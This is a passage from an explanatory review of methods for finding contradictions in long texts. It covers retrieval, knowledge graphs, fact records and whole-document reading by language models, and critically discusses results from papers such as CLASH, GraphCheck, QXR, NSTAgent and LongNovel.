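Here v_j(q) and v_j(d) are the jth values of the query and the stored sentence. The weights a_j, between 0 and 1, measure how definite that value is for each sentence. Two sentences that agree can both be far from a third without being far from each other, which avoids the problem with cosine similarity.

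In practice, the values mostly record which numbers a sentence mentions, and 61% of the test queries involved a changed number. The values don't capture a number's size, so "about 1,200" conflicts with "1,250" as strongly as "1,200" does with "9,000".

The 1.2% result is less of a problem for fact-checking than it seems, because a checker passes several sentences to the verifier, which will still see the contradiction if it ranks second or third. Banerjee and Usbeck report a ranking score that would be 0.63 if the contradiction always came second and 0.50 if it always came third. Cosine similarity scored 0.535, so the contradiction was usually near the top.

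Repetition can also hide a contradiction. Suppose the manufacturer's report gives the plant's 2021 output on page 40 and repeats it in the summary, a table and the conclusion. With K = 3, a search for sentences like the one on page 40 could return the three repetitions and miss the sentence about the closure on page 3. The verifier would then count copies of the same mistake as strong support for the claim.

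### A contradiction with no words in common

Similarity search has a different problem when two passages conflict only through an inference. Suppose a report contains these sentences on distant pages:

- Page 8: "The canteen served 300 lunches a day throughout 2022."
- Page 31: "Since 2020, every employee has worked from home."

Someone who reads the two sentences together will probably notice the conflict, because people who eat lunch in a canteen aren't at home. But one sentence is about catering and the other about working arrangements, so a search based on page 31 would return sentences about laptops, home-working allowances and video calls. With K = 3, the canteen sentence would almost certainly not reach the verifier, however good the verifier was at judging the pair.

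A full scan would at least give the verifier both sentences. Retrieval saves computation by checking a claim only against passages that resemble it, but here the relevant evidence doesn't resemble the claim.

One possible remedy is to have a language model rewrite the query, either by adding likely clues to the claim or by writing a new sentence to search for. *ELITE* (2025), which tests embedding searches on questions about novels, argues that this may not work reliably. Added text is sure to move a query closer to the answer only if the model already knows the answer, and it can introduce noise.

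The objection is weaker for direct contradictions, because a model can reverse a statement without access to the rest of the report. For the claim about home working, it could write "Some employees still work at the office", which is somewhat closer to the canteen sentence. But a closer match would require the model to predict that the relevant evidence is about lunch.

### A two-stage search for contradictions

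Sami and colleagues combine several remedies in CLASH, their system for finding contradictions in policy documents. The paper's abstract gives a total of over 1.5 million pairs for 1,700 clauses, but 1,700 clauses form only 1.44 million pairs. The larger figure matches the number of pairs formed by the 1,755 clauses in their local-government collection.

The first stage reduces these pairs to a manageable number:

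1. A language model writes a sentence explaining what each clause does and whom it covers, using a summary of the document and the two clauses on either side. The program puts this sentence before the clause.
2. The program computes embeddings and finds the 50 clauses most similar to each one.
3. The model writes an imaginary clause that would contradict the original. For example, it turns a ban on taking leave in the final two weeks of employment into permission to take it.
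4. The program averages each candidate's similarity to the original clause and to the imaginary one, and keeps the top 25.
5. GPT-5 mini screens the resulting pairs, about 31,000 after the removal of duplicates, and keeps any that might conflict.

In the second stage, a stronger model judges each remaining pair together with the surrounding clauses. This step cut GPT-5.1's false alarms from 29 to 5 in the local-government policies.

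The sentence added in the first stage matters because clauses often don't state their topic. For example, "The supervisor shall approve all requests" could be about leave, overtime or purchases. The table shows the share of planted contradictions for which the search returned a correct clause in its top 20 results.

| Search method | Local government | University |
|---|---|---|
| Clause alone | 80% | 74% |
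| Clause with added sentence | 81% | 98% |
| With reranking by the imaginary clause | 88% | 100% |
| Search with the imaginary clause alone | 92% | 100% |

Context helped a lot with the university's policies, which have parallel rules for faculty, staff and temporary employees, but barely helped with the local-government policies. The imaginary clause was more useful there, especially when the two real clauses used different vocabulary. Searching with the imaginary clause alone found the most contradictions in the top 20, but Sami and colleagues chose reranking because it tended to place them higher.

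A plain word-matching search found 78% of the local-government contradictions and 98% of the university's. Most of the planted contradictions must therefore have shared words with the clauses they contradicted, or with the sentences added to them, so the test is weak evidence about cases like the canteen. There, the added sentence might help more than the imaginary clause. A note that the canteen serves staff at headquarters would bring that passage closer to one about where employees work, but nobody has tested this.

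Of the 100 local-government contradictions, the first stage, search and screening, kept 92, and GPT-5.1 confirmed 76 of those in the second. The verifier therefore rejected 16 real contradictions, twice as many as the first stage missed, and in most cases it classified the clauses as applying to different situations. All the verifiers did better when both clauses were in the same document, finding 82–94% of those contradictions but only 55–59% of those between documents.

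GPT-5.1's F1 was 0.840 for the local government and 0.869 for the university. When a conventional entailment model replaced it in the second stage, the scores were 0.611 and 0.469. (CLASH's abstract puts the alternatives at 0.340 or less in matched comparisons, which doesn't fit these results.)

Sami and colleagues also gave whole documents to two other language models and asked for every internal contradiction. The models found more than 90% of the planted contradictions, but less than 14% of their reports were correct.

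CLASH's reported precision may be higher than it would be in normal use. The scoring ignored flagged pairs that matched a planted clause with an unrelated real clause, on the grounds that planting had caused these matches. This seems to have removed 184 of the 490 local-government pairs flagged in the first stage.

The system also found five contradictions that nobody had planted, three in the university's regulations and two in a federal agency's personnel policies. One university regulation requires employees to be "in pay status" to receive any pay increase, but also guarantees people returning from unpaid leave the mandatory increases granted while they were away. Sami and colleagues confirmed all five against the original documents. Nobody has counted the real contradictions in these collections, so the share that CLASH missed is unknown.

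## Graphs and running records of facts

Windows and searches both compare passages of text. A third approach goes through the text once and turns its statements into short entries in a standard form. Each entry has a key, such as a person, a date or a type of relation, and the program compares entries that share a key, however far apart the original sentences are.

### How a record brings distant sentences together

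Suppose a novel takes place over one summer. A language model reads it a chapter at a time and extracts two statements about a boy's age:

| Chapter | Sentence | Person | Attribute | Time | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Tom Hale was twelve that June." | Tom Hale | age | June | 12 |
| 30 | "Tom was fourteen that August." | Tom Hale | age | August | 14 |

The program groups entries by person and attribute, then passes both ages to a verifier. The verifier reports a contradiction because Tom can't age two years in two months. An age of 13 would be possible, since he could have had a birthday. This method never requires the model to read more than one chapter at a time, so the 29-chapter gap doesn't prevent it from finding the contradiction.

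The sentence in chapter 30 might instead be "The ferryman's son was fourteen that August." If the model doesn't link the ferryman's son to Tom, it records a second person. Each person then has only one age, so the check misses the contradiction. To label the fact in chapter 30 correctly, the model may need information from chapter 9, where Tom's father takes a job on the ferry. The opposite mistake, merging two different boys called Tom, would create a contradiction that isn't in the novel.

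A record therefore replaces the task of comparing distant facts with the task of recognising the same person or thing in distant passages, so distance is still a problem. The new task may be easier, because a list of names and aliases is much shorter than the text. In the "northern site" version of the Leeds example, a program can merge the two entries once it reads on page 12 that the northern site is the Leeds plant. The merged entry then contains both the closure in 2019 and the output in 2021.

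The program will still miss that contradiction if its keys are too narrow. "Closed" and "output" are different attributes, so a program that compares only entries with the same entity and attribute never compares these two entries. Comparing all entries about the same entity would work, but it takes more verdicts, though still far fewer than comparing every pair in the text. A text with 1,000 claims has 499,500 pairs. If the claims are divided equally among 50 entities, 9,500 pairs share an entity. If each entity's claims are also divided equally among ten attributes, only 500 pairs share both.

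Neither key would help with the canteen and the employees who work from home unless the model also recorded that the people eating lunch were employees at the office.

### A graph beside the text

A knowledge graph stores facts as a network, with entities as nodes and relations as labelled links between them. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GraphCheck*, used such graphs for source checking. Their method has four steps:

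1. A language model extracts triples, each made up of an entity, a relation and another entity, from the source and from the claim.
2. A graph neural network updates the numbers that represent each entity using those of its neighbours. It then adds them up to give one vector for the source and one for the claim.
3. A small trained component converts these vectors into a form that a language model can take as input.
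4. The language model receives both vectors, along with the full source and claim, and decides whether the source supports the claim.

In one example, the source graph contains a triple stating that Dr. Erica Pan is California's state epidemiologist and another stating that she advised pausing use of Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine. Together they show that California's epidemiologist recommended the pause. Both triples contain her name, so the graph links them wherever the two facts appear in the source. In principle, this lets a checker combine evidence from separate parts of the source.

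Chen and colleagues trained the graph network on synthetic examples from a set of 14,000 and left the language model unchanged. The table gives Llama 3.3 70B's balanced accuracy, a measure on which guessing scores 50%.

| Dataset | Average source length | Model alone | With graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 500 | 53.5% | 62.4% |
| ExpertQA | 432 | 54.3% | 60.3% |
| SummEval | 359 | 57.6% | 67.3% |
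| AggreFact-XSum | 324 | 60.1% | 72.9% |
| SciFact | 249 | 85.7% | 89.4% |
| PubHealth | 77 | 76.9% | 73.6% |
| COVID-Fact | 72 | 69.0% | 71.5% |

The average rose from 65.3% to 71.1%. MiniCheck averaged 68.1%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 73.6% without graphs. With Qwen2.5 72B as the language model, the gain was 7.1 points, which is the figure Chen and colleagues give in their published abstract.

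The paper concludes that graphs help most with longer texts. But on the four datasets with the longest sources, the model without graphs did little better than guessing, so it had more room to improve. Only the version with graphs was trained on fact-checking examples, which may account for part of the gain.

The sources are also too short to test the problem with windows. Even the longest set averages about 500 words or tokens per source, roughly the length of one of Yu and colleagues' 25-sentence windows. The language model received the whole source both with and without graphs, so the experiment can't show whether a graph recovers evidence that a window leaves out.

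A poor graph can make the verdict worse. When Chen and colleagues used a small model, Llama 8B, to extract triples from a text about a cancelled exam, the model omitted the day and the reason for the cancellation. The verdict was wrong, although the full text was still in the input. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model relies more on the graph as texts get longer, which would make missing facts more harmful in long documents, where graphs should be most useful.

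### Facts with qualifiers

A triple has no place for details such as dates and conditions. If a program records only "Leeds plant, produced, 4,000 pumps" and "Leeds plant, produced, 6,000 pumps", figures for two different years look like a contradiction.

In *Hallucination Detection in Long-Form Text Generated by LLMs*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) attach qualifiers to each triple, so the first fact could become "Leeds plant, produced, 4,000 pumps; year: 2021". A graph of such facts is called hyper-relational. Their method, HRKG-HD, gives every fact its own node and links that node to the entities and qualifiers in the fact.

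HRKG-HD has the language model write the same article five more times and compares the facts in the original with those in the new versions. It doesn't check the article against sources or for internal consistency. If the model invented a detail, the other versions will probably contain something different, but the comparison won't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

Two facts match if they have the same subject, similar relations and at least one type of qualifier in common. Their consistency score is:

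C = S(o, o′) + (1/n) × the sum, over k = 1 to n, of S(v_k, v_k′)

Here S measures similarity in meaning, o and o′ are the objects of the two facts, and v_k and v_k′ are the values of their n shared qualifiers. When a fact has no match, the program turns it into a question and checks the language model's answer. It flags a sentence if the sentence's facts score below a threshold.

Li and colleagues tested this on their own benchmark, LHD, which has 300 generated Wikipedia-style articles. They grouped the false facts by the average number of steps in the graph between each one and its relevant facts. The table compares HRKG-HD with GCA, an earlier method that also compares several versions of a text but uses plain triples.

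| Steps in the graph | F1, GCA | F1, HRKG-HD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| 1–2 | 0.658 | 0.671 |
| 3 or more | 0.672 | 0.775 |

The large gain in the last row does not clearly show that the method helps with distant evidence, because steps in a graph are a poor measure of distance in a text. Facts three steps apart can be in adjacent sentences. The groups are also based on HRKG-HD's own type of graph, which may favour the method. And the articles average only 644 tokens, so most windows would cover a large part of them.

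A more basic problem is that annotators labelled 91% of the benchmark's sentences false, so a program that flagged every sentence would be right 91% of the time and have an F1 of 0.95. HRKG-HD was right about 74.3% of sentences, with an F1 of 0.724, and the other methods did worse. One possible reason for the low scores is that, for at least two of the other methods, the researchers considered only thresholds at or above the method's average score, which could stop a method from flagging nearly everything. The results may still indicate which method ranks facts better, but they don't show that any method is useful on these articles.

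HRKG-HD's sentence-level F1 fell to 0.582 without qualifiers. This suggests that qualifiers matter, although removing them also changes which facts the program can match.

Li and colleagues also deleted extracted facts at random. With 40% missing, the method was still right 63.0% of the time on a sample of 50 articles, probably because asking the language model about unmatched facts made up for some of the losses. A program that checks a text against itself has no such fallback, because it needs both conflicting facts. If 40% of facts were missing at random, it would have both facts for only 36% of contradictions. With 10% missing, it would miss 19% of contradictions between two facts and 27% of those among three.

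### Facts that change over time

Some facts are true for only part of a story, so *FACTTRACK* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives each fact a period during which it holds. For every event in a story outline, a language model lists what must be true beforehand and what is true afterwards. A fact that the event doesn't change goes on both lists.

In the paper's example, Eva is in a store after one event and has left it after the next. The program treats the second fact as an update and ends the period in which the first fact holds. It flags a contradiction only when the result of an earlier event conflicts with a requirement of a later one and the periods in which they hold overlap. If a third event required Eva to be in the store and nothing had brought her back, the program would flag a contradiction.

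Recording requirements would also help with the Leeds plant. The plant is closed from 2019, but it must be open to produce anything in 2021. Both facts are now about whether the plant is open, so they share even the narrower key.

The same approach can hide mistakes, though. Suppose a report gives the plant's capacity as 500 pumps a week on page 3 and 800 on page 40. If the language model wrongly attributes the second figure to an expansion, the program will record a change instead of a contradiction. Lyu and colleagues also date facts by their position in the narration, so events in a flashback would be dated too late. A research report would need dates from the text, because it can describe 2021 before 2019.

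FactTrack's evaluation used GPT-4 to rate how contradictory each flagged pair of events was, from 1 to 5. When both methods used Llama 2 7B, FactTrack's pairs scored 0.384 points higher than the baseline's. The ratings cover only flagged pairs, so they don't measure how many contradictions each method missed.

### Claims that conflict only as a set

A program can compare every pair of facts correctly and still miss a contradiction. Consider three claims from a report:

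- Page 3: the Leeds plant opened before the York plant.
- Page 17: the York plant opened before the Hull plant.
- Page 40: the Hull plant opened before the Leeds plant.

Any two of these claims can be true together, but all three can't. Each claim concerns only two plants, so no plant's entry in a record contains all three. To find the conflict, a program would have to follow the links from Leeds to York to Hull and back. With a longer chain of plants, comparing claims three at a time would also miss the conflict.

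He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, prove that checking claims in pairs can't guarantee that the whole set is consistent. They look for minimal conflicting groups, in which the claims can't all be true but become consistent if any one is removed. The three claims above form such a group.

To restore consistency, a program has to remove at least one claim from every conflicting group. The removed claims form a hitting set, and removing the smallest one keeps the most claims. Suppose the report also states that the Leeds plant opened in 1990 and the Hull plant in 1995. These two dates and the claim on page 40 form a second conflicting group. The claim on page 40 is in both groups, so removing it alone resolves both conflicts, while removing the claim on page 3 would leave the second conflict.

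Removing the fewest claims doesn't always remove the false ones. If the dates and the claim on page 3 are wrong, the claim on page 40 could be true. He and colleagues warn that a consistent set of claims may still be false. The list of groups of conflicting claims is therefore more useful to someone checking a report than the suggested deletions.

Their program, QXR, finds and removes conflicts in four steps:

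1. A language model judges whether the whole set of claims is consistent.
2. If it isn't, the program tests smaller and smaller parts until it has isolated one minimal group. When both halves of a set are consistent but the whole isn't, it keeps one half in place while narrowing down the other, so it doesn't lose conflicts that cross the division.
3. It removes a small hitting set, chosen by a fast method that doesn't guarantee the smallest.
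4. It repeats the process until the language model judges the remaining claims consistent.

With a perfect judge, finding a group of k conflicting claims among N takes a number of calls roughly proportional to k log N. For three conflicting claims among 1,000, that means tens of calls instead of 499,500 pairwise comparisons. However, some of those calls require the language model to judge hundreds of claims at once, and He and colleagues expect its judgments to become less reliable as the number of claims grows.

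The test of QXR used sets averaging 28 claims from VitaminC, each with two to six planted contradictions. The baseline prompted a model once for the largest consistent subset. Here, precision is the share of retained claims that are sound, and recall is the share of sound claims that are retained.

| Model | Precision, one prompt | Recall, one prompt | Precision, QXR | Recall, QXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
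| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.997 | 0.617 | 0.975 | 0.957 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.654 | 0.574 | 0.985 | 0.968 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.980 | 0.730 | 0.973 | 0.990 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.984 | 0.926 | 0.956 | 0.995 |

An average set had about 24 sound claims and four that needed removing. With one prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 removed nearly all the bad claims but also about nine sound ones. With QXR, it removed only about one sound claim but left in about one in seven of the bad ones.

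A program that removed nothing would have an F1 of about 0.92. With a single prompt, six of the seven models tested scored lower than that, while all seven scored at least 0.96 with QXR. The advantage was smaller on a second dataset, FEVER, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher with a single prompt (0.989) than with QXR (0.964).

The VitaminC experiment doesn't test the kind of conflict that motivates the method, because every planted contradiction is between two claims. The sets are also small, since at 25 claims a page, 28 claims would fill only about one page of the forty-page report.

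### A record that guides a writer

NSTAgent, the system that Wan and Chen built, keeps a record while it writes a story. After each chapter, the language model updates three lists:

- For each character, a description of their current location, goals, relationships, knowledge, possessions and condition. A new description replaces the old one.
- Past events that could matter later and aren't already in the story's outline.
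- Open obligations, such as an unexplained clue or a promised confrontation. The model removes each one when the story fulfils it.

When the model writes a chapter, it receives the outline and the record but none of the earlier chapters. It can use tools to read or search those chapters and to correct mistakes. At the end of one 110,700-word story, the record had 17 characters, 153 past events and six open obligations. The record was about 18,500 words long, a sixth of the story's length.

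To test what each part contributes, Wan and Chen had DeepSeek-V4-Flash write stories of about 20,000 words from 100 prompts. They also tried a rolling summary, which the model rewrites as ordinary prose after every chapter. The table shows contradictions per 10,000 words, counted by a language model in roughly the last half of each story.

| Version | Contradictions | Increase over full system | 95% interval for the increase |
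|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 8.35 | – | – |
| Without the record | 9.40 | 1.05 | 0.16 to 1.95 |
| Without the lookback tools | 9.79 | 1.44 | 0.61 to 2.23 |
| Rolling summary instead | 10.92 | 2.57 | 1.63 to 3.52 |

Both the record and the tools for looking back at earlier chapters helped. Without the record, the model made more mistakes about characters' memories and left more plot threads unresolved, even though it looked back far more often. It made about the same number of mistakes about quantities. Without the lookback tools, it made more mistakes about geography and durations.

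These results measure how many contradictions a writer makes, so they can't show how many a checker would find. But they suggest that a record can't fully replace the text, so a checker that finds two conflicting entries should return to the original sentences before reporting an error.

Separate entries are probably better than a summary for checking, too. In one story written with a rolling summary, a doctor said she was born in 1961. The summary later gave the year as "approximately 1963", and a later chapter gave the date as 6 February 1963. In NSTAgent's version of the story, she was born in 1969, and that year stayed the same in every later update of the record. A checker that relied on repeatedly rewritten summaries could introduce errors of its own or lose the details it needs to find existing ones.

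A checker, however, should keep old descriptions when it adds new ones, because it can find a conflict only if it has both values. In another of NSTAgent's stories, Bishop Armitage became Bishop Haldane in a later chapter, and the new name went into the record and stayed there. The same story gave a girl's age at her exorcism as nine in the opening chapter and eight in a flashback. Wan and Chen point out that their system does not automatically compare new entries with earlier chapters, and they propose adding this next.

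### What a record costs

Keeping a record can take far more work than reading the text. *Generating Long-form Story Using Dynamic Hierarchical Outlining with Memory-Enhancement* (2024) describes DOME, a writing system that stores its story in a knowledge graph with times attached. DOME retrieves facts from the graph as it writes and also uses it to look for conflicts. Wan and Chen measured the cost of writing a 10,000-word story with DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

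| Method | Calls to the model | Cost | Contradictions per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole story in one go | 2 | $0.02 | 9.3 |
| Rolling summary | 40 | $0.19 | 9.2 |
| NSTAgent | 68 | $0.17 | 6.4 |
| DOME | 3,501 | $0.76 | 16.8 |

DOME made 51 times as many calls as NSTAgent because it processes triples one at a time. Each call is short, averaging about 490 input tokens, so DOME cost only about 4.5 times as much.

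DOME's stories also had the most contradictions, but this is weak evidence against graphs. Wan and Chen ran an adapted version of DOME on only 20 prompts, compared with 100 for the other methods.

Another small test gave mixed results for DOME. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConWriter*, compared it with writing in one go and with their own system. ConWriter lists the conditions each scene requires, the changes it must produce and those it must not make, then checks the draft against this list and rewrites sentences that break it. In stories with a target of 3,000 words, DOME made fewer contradictions per 10,000 words than writing in one go when both used DeepSeek-V4-Flash (0.70 compared with 1.07), but more when both used Qwen3.5-Plus (0.85 compared with 0.17).

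ConWriter did best with both models, scoring 0.04 with Qwen3.5-Plus, but each figure comes from only 20 stories. The Qwen averages imply that ConWriter and writing in one go each produced one contradiction in total, and that ConWriter scored lower because its contradiction was in a much longer story.

A checker would probably need far fewer calls than DOME, because it starts with a finished text and can extract the facts from each passage once. Most of the work would then be comparing entries, and the number of comparisons depends on how broad the keys are. GraphCheck needs only one call for each verdict, not counting the calls that extract the triples. A program can reuse the source's graph for every claim, so extraction adds fewer calls per claim when many claims are checked against the same source.

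Costs can also rise if a program sends the whole record to the model each time. NSTAgent does this, and its input grew from 0.7 million tokens for a 10,000-word story to 7.5 million for a 100,000-word one. The longer story cost $1.32 because the provider charges much less for text it has recently processed. It would have cost $2.28 without that discount.

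## Reading the whole document at once

A language model that receives an entire text can compare any two passages in it, however far apart they are. Many models now accept 100,000 tokens or more, and a forty-page report takes about 26,000. In Fukui's small experiment, one model instance that read whole documents found 87.5% of the planted contradictions, but the results of larger tests are less encouraging. Most of these larger tests plant errors in a text, give a model all of it, and count how many errors the model finds.

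### ConStory-Checker and two professional writers

ConStory-Checker, the program that measured the gaps in ConStory-Bench, uses o4-mini to read whole stories. To test the program, *Lost in Stories* used another 2025 model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, to write 200 stories containing 1,000 deliberate errors, 200 in each category. Two professional web novelists also looked for these errors, and the table gives their average result.

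| Category | Recall, ConStory-Checker | Precision, ConStory-Checker | Recall, writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 60.5% | 96.0% | 24.2% |
| Factual detail | 62.5% | 84.5% | 6.8% |
| Timeline and plot | 60.0% | 81.6% | 20.3% |
| World-building | 57.0% | 91.2% | 9.0% |
| Narrative style | 35.0% | 92.1% | 9.0% |
| All | 55.0% | 88.4% | 13.9% |

ConStory-Checker found 550 of the errors. The paper's text gives 171 for the writers, but its table gives an average of 138.5. Both figures would be right if one writer found 171 and the other found 106.

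The writers' results are a poor measure of how well people can do this task. They finished all 200 stories within two days, at a dollar a story. If each of them read every story and worked ten hours a day, they had six minutes per story, including the time to quote and explain each error. In the main benchmark, the same model's stories averaged 5,424 words, which would take most people more than 20 minutes to read.

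The checker's precision may be higher than the table shows. It made 72 reports that matched no planted error, or 0.36 per story. In this model's ordinary stories, which had no planted errors, it reported 0.27 errors per story. Some of the 72 could therefore be real contradictions that the model introduced by accident, though the test counted them all as false alarms.

The checker still missed 45% of the errors, even though both halves of every contradiction were in its input. Distance doesn't seem to be the main reason. Recall was lowest for narrative style errors. That category includes switches of narrator, which had by far the shortest gaps in ConStory-Bench.

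### Finding two sentences among thousands of pairs

Recognising a contradiction is easier when someone has already pointed to it. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, 2025) describes a test of plot-hole detection that happens to show how much easier. A program takes a fact from the first act of a human-written story, such as a character's nationality. GPT-4-turbo rewrites the story as if that fact were false, and the program joins the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts.

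GPT-4o then judged each story with the altered lines marked. A story passed only if GPT-4o found a contradiction in those lines in at least four of five attempts. Human annotators reviewed about 300 of the stories that passed and accepted 207. GPT-4o had therefore recognised every error in the final set when the altered lines were marked.

Without the marks, most of the models tested struggled, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, which were current in early 2025. The main set contains the 207 altered stories and 207 unaltered ones, averaging 731 words. On a second set of 200 stories averaging 2,703 words, almost all the models did little better than chance at telling whether a story had a plot hole. Giving o1 and o3-mini more time to reason didn't help, and sometimes made their results worse.

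Even the longer stories would fit in an 8,000-token window, so input limits can't explain these results. The number of sentence pairs that could conflict may matter more. At 20 words a sentence, a 731-word story has about 670 pairs, while a 2,703-word story has about 9,000.

However, the two sets differ in more than length, since the longer stories are all fairy tales and come from a different collection. Some unaltered stories may also have plot holes, and a model that found one would lose a point.

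Ahuja and colleagues also ran their best detector on summaries and modern retellings written by language models. It flagged plot holes over 50% more often in the summaries than in the human originals, and over 100% more often in the retellings. A summary can leave out the event that explains a later one, so some of the flagged plot holes may result from shortening the story rather than from a mistake about the plot.

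### Right verdicts with the wrong evidence

A model can also flag a faulty document without finding its error. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens. It uses ContraDoc, a 2024 dataset of 449 documents that each contain one planted inconsistent sentence and 442 that contain none. The documents average 37.5 sentences, which would fill less than two pages of the forty-page report. The table gives the results for GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

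| Method | Faulty documents flagged | Sound documents flagged | Planted sentence quoted | Sentences quoted when flagging a faulty document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 76% | 40% | 54% | 2.1 |
| Several runs combined | 79% | 30% | 56% | 3.0 |
| One prompt, then self-review | 67% | 14% | 49% | 2.1 |
| Delete quoted sentences and repeat | 76% | 40% | 63% | 6.4 |
| Delete, repeat, then filter | 76% | 40% | 57% | 2.3 |

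With one prompt, GPT-4o flagged 76% of the faulty documents but quoted the planted sentence in 54%. In another 23% (after rounding), it flagged the document correctly but didn't quote the error. It also flagged 40% of the sound documents. Llama 3.2 90B flagged 62% of the faulty documents, quoting the planted sentence in 41%, and flagged 25% of the sound ones.

The fourth method, Tan and colleagues' own, deletes the sentences that the model quotes and prompts the model again, repeating this until it reports no contradiction. The share of planted sentences found rose from 54% to 63%, so later passes caught some errors that earlier ones had missed. But the model also quoted three times as many sentences. In a final step, the model reviews the quoted sentences and keeps those it still classifies as inconsistent. This step removed most of the extra sentences, but also most of the gain.

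To test documents with more than one error, the researchers joined pairs of faulty documents. The resulting texts average 76 sentences and contain two planted errors each. When they combined several runs, GPT-4o quoted 39% of the planted sentences, compared with 56% in the single documents. It quoted both planted sentences in only 4.6% of the joined texts.

If finding one error had no effect on finding the other, GPT-4o should have quoted both in about 15% of the texts. One explanation is that it often stops looking once it has found a contradiction. Another is that it searches one half of the text more carefully than the other. The instructions may contribute, because they ask whether the document contains any contradictions and don't explicitly ask for all of them.

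### Checking summaries against whole novels

Source checking avoids part of this difficulty because the program is given the statements to check. *LongNovel* (2026) tests it on 600 summaries of passages from Chinese novels and English books, which are about 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 or 100,000 tokens long. Half the summaries contain errors. Language models made some of these errors while writing the summaries, and other models planted the rest. The model being tested receives the whole passage and summary, then scores the summary from 0 to 5. A score below 3 counts as judging the summary faulty.

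The table gives balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 0.50.

| Model | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.785 | 0.810 | 0.830 | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.2-chat | 0.785 | 0.770 | 0.810 | 0.740 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.755 | 0.665 | 0.680 | 0.670 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.755 | 0.735 | 0.680 | 0.670 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.590 | 0.575 | 0.597 | 0.580 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.568 | 0.608 | 0.533 | 0.480 |
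| Qwen3-8B, trained on the benchmark's data | 0.773 | 0.770 | 0.800 | 0.760 |

*LongNovel* concludes that accuracy declines with length, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the newest DeepSeek model in the test, did slightly better on the longest passages than on the shortest. GPT-5.2-chat's drop at 100,000 tokens could be due to chance, since the test has only 100 summaries of that length and the 95% interval for its score runs from 0.65 to 0.82.

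For DeepSeek-V3, the decline came from missed errors. It flagged 58% of the faulty summaries at 16,000 tokens and 36% at 100,000, while the share of sound summaries it passed rose from 93% to 98%. A user checking long texts would see fewer warnings and might wrongly conclude that the summaries were better.

Training raised the small Qwen3-8B from chance level to 0.76 at 100,000 tokens, although its training passages were no longer than about 32,000. As with ContextCheck, the same process produced the training and test examples, so the gain may be smaller on other material. The English passages also include classics such as *Tess of the d'Urbervilles*, and a model that already knows the plot may not need the text.

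A model with all the evidence in its input could still use the wrong part. In one novel, an emperor leads 40,000 troops against a rebellion after sending another 70,000 to a different war. The summary has him put down the rebellion with 70,000, the number from the other war, and a DeepSeek-V4 model gave it full marks.

GPT-5.2-chat found 83% of the wrong numbers but only 36% of the errors in the order of events. A single sentence can refute a wrong number, but checking the order of two events often requires comparing two distant passages. Evidence split across a document may therefore be difficult to use even when the model reads the whole document at once.

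### Whole passages compared with parts of them

The same benchmark compares whole-document reading with a sliding-window method. This method cuts the summary into pieces of about 75 characters, extended to complete sentences, and finds the part of the novel that best matches each piece. It assumes that the summary follows the novel's order, so no match may come earlier in the novel than the previous one. The model then checks each piece against a wide stretch of text around its match. If the piece fails, the model checks it again against the whole passage. The summary counts as faulty if any piece fails both checks.

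| Model | Length in tokens | Whole passage | Sliding window |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-chat | 64,000 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.2-chat | 100,000 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 64,000 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100,000 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

With GPT-5.2-chat, checking the whole document at once and checking it with a sliding window worked about equally well. With DeepSeek-V3, the sliding window did no better than guessing because it flagged nearly everything. At 100,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V3 passed 98% of the sound summaries when it checked them whole and 8% when it checked them in pieces.

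That collapse doesn't require a very high error rate. If a summary has 20 pieces and mistakes are independent, wrongly rejecting 12% of the pieces would leave only 8% of sound summaries unflagged. The second check against the whole passage should have reversed many rejections caused by missing context, so that was probably not the main problem.

This is a mild test of windows because the model still read about 59,000 tokens per call on average for the 100,000-token passages, more than half the text. A verifier limited to 500 words would lose much more.

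### Putting the summary first or last

The order of the input also matters. In the results above, the summary came after the novel. *LongNovel* repeated the test with the summary first, so the model read the claims before the evidence.

| Model | 64,000 tokens, summary last | 64,000, summary first | 100,000, summary last | 100,000, summary first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
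| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.2-chat | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.59 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 28 points at 64,000 tokens and scored below chance, possibly because the benchmark counts any answer without a valid score as wrong. GPT-5.2-chat lost only three points, and Qwen3-8B improved.

Putting the summary last is therefore a sensible default, but it does not work best for every model. Bernardelle and colleagues similarly found that some models used evidence much less well when it was in the middle of the input. In internal consistency checking, the claims and the evidence are the same text, so putting them in a better order would mean rearranging the document.

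### Why longer stories seem to have fewer errors

Length causes a different problem when a model has to list every contradiction in a text. Wan and Chen gave 20 prompts to an early version of their writing system, NSTAgent, and had it write stories of three lengths. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then judged the complete stories.

| Story length in words | Contradictions reported | Per 10,000 words | Subtypes reported | Per 10,000 words |
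|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 3.7 | 1.78 | 3.1 | 1.47 |
| 50,000 | 6.8 | 1.32 | 4.5 | 0.87 |
| 100,000 | 9.3 | 0.91 | 5.1 | 0.50 |

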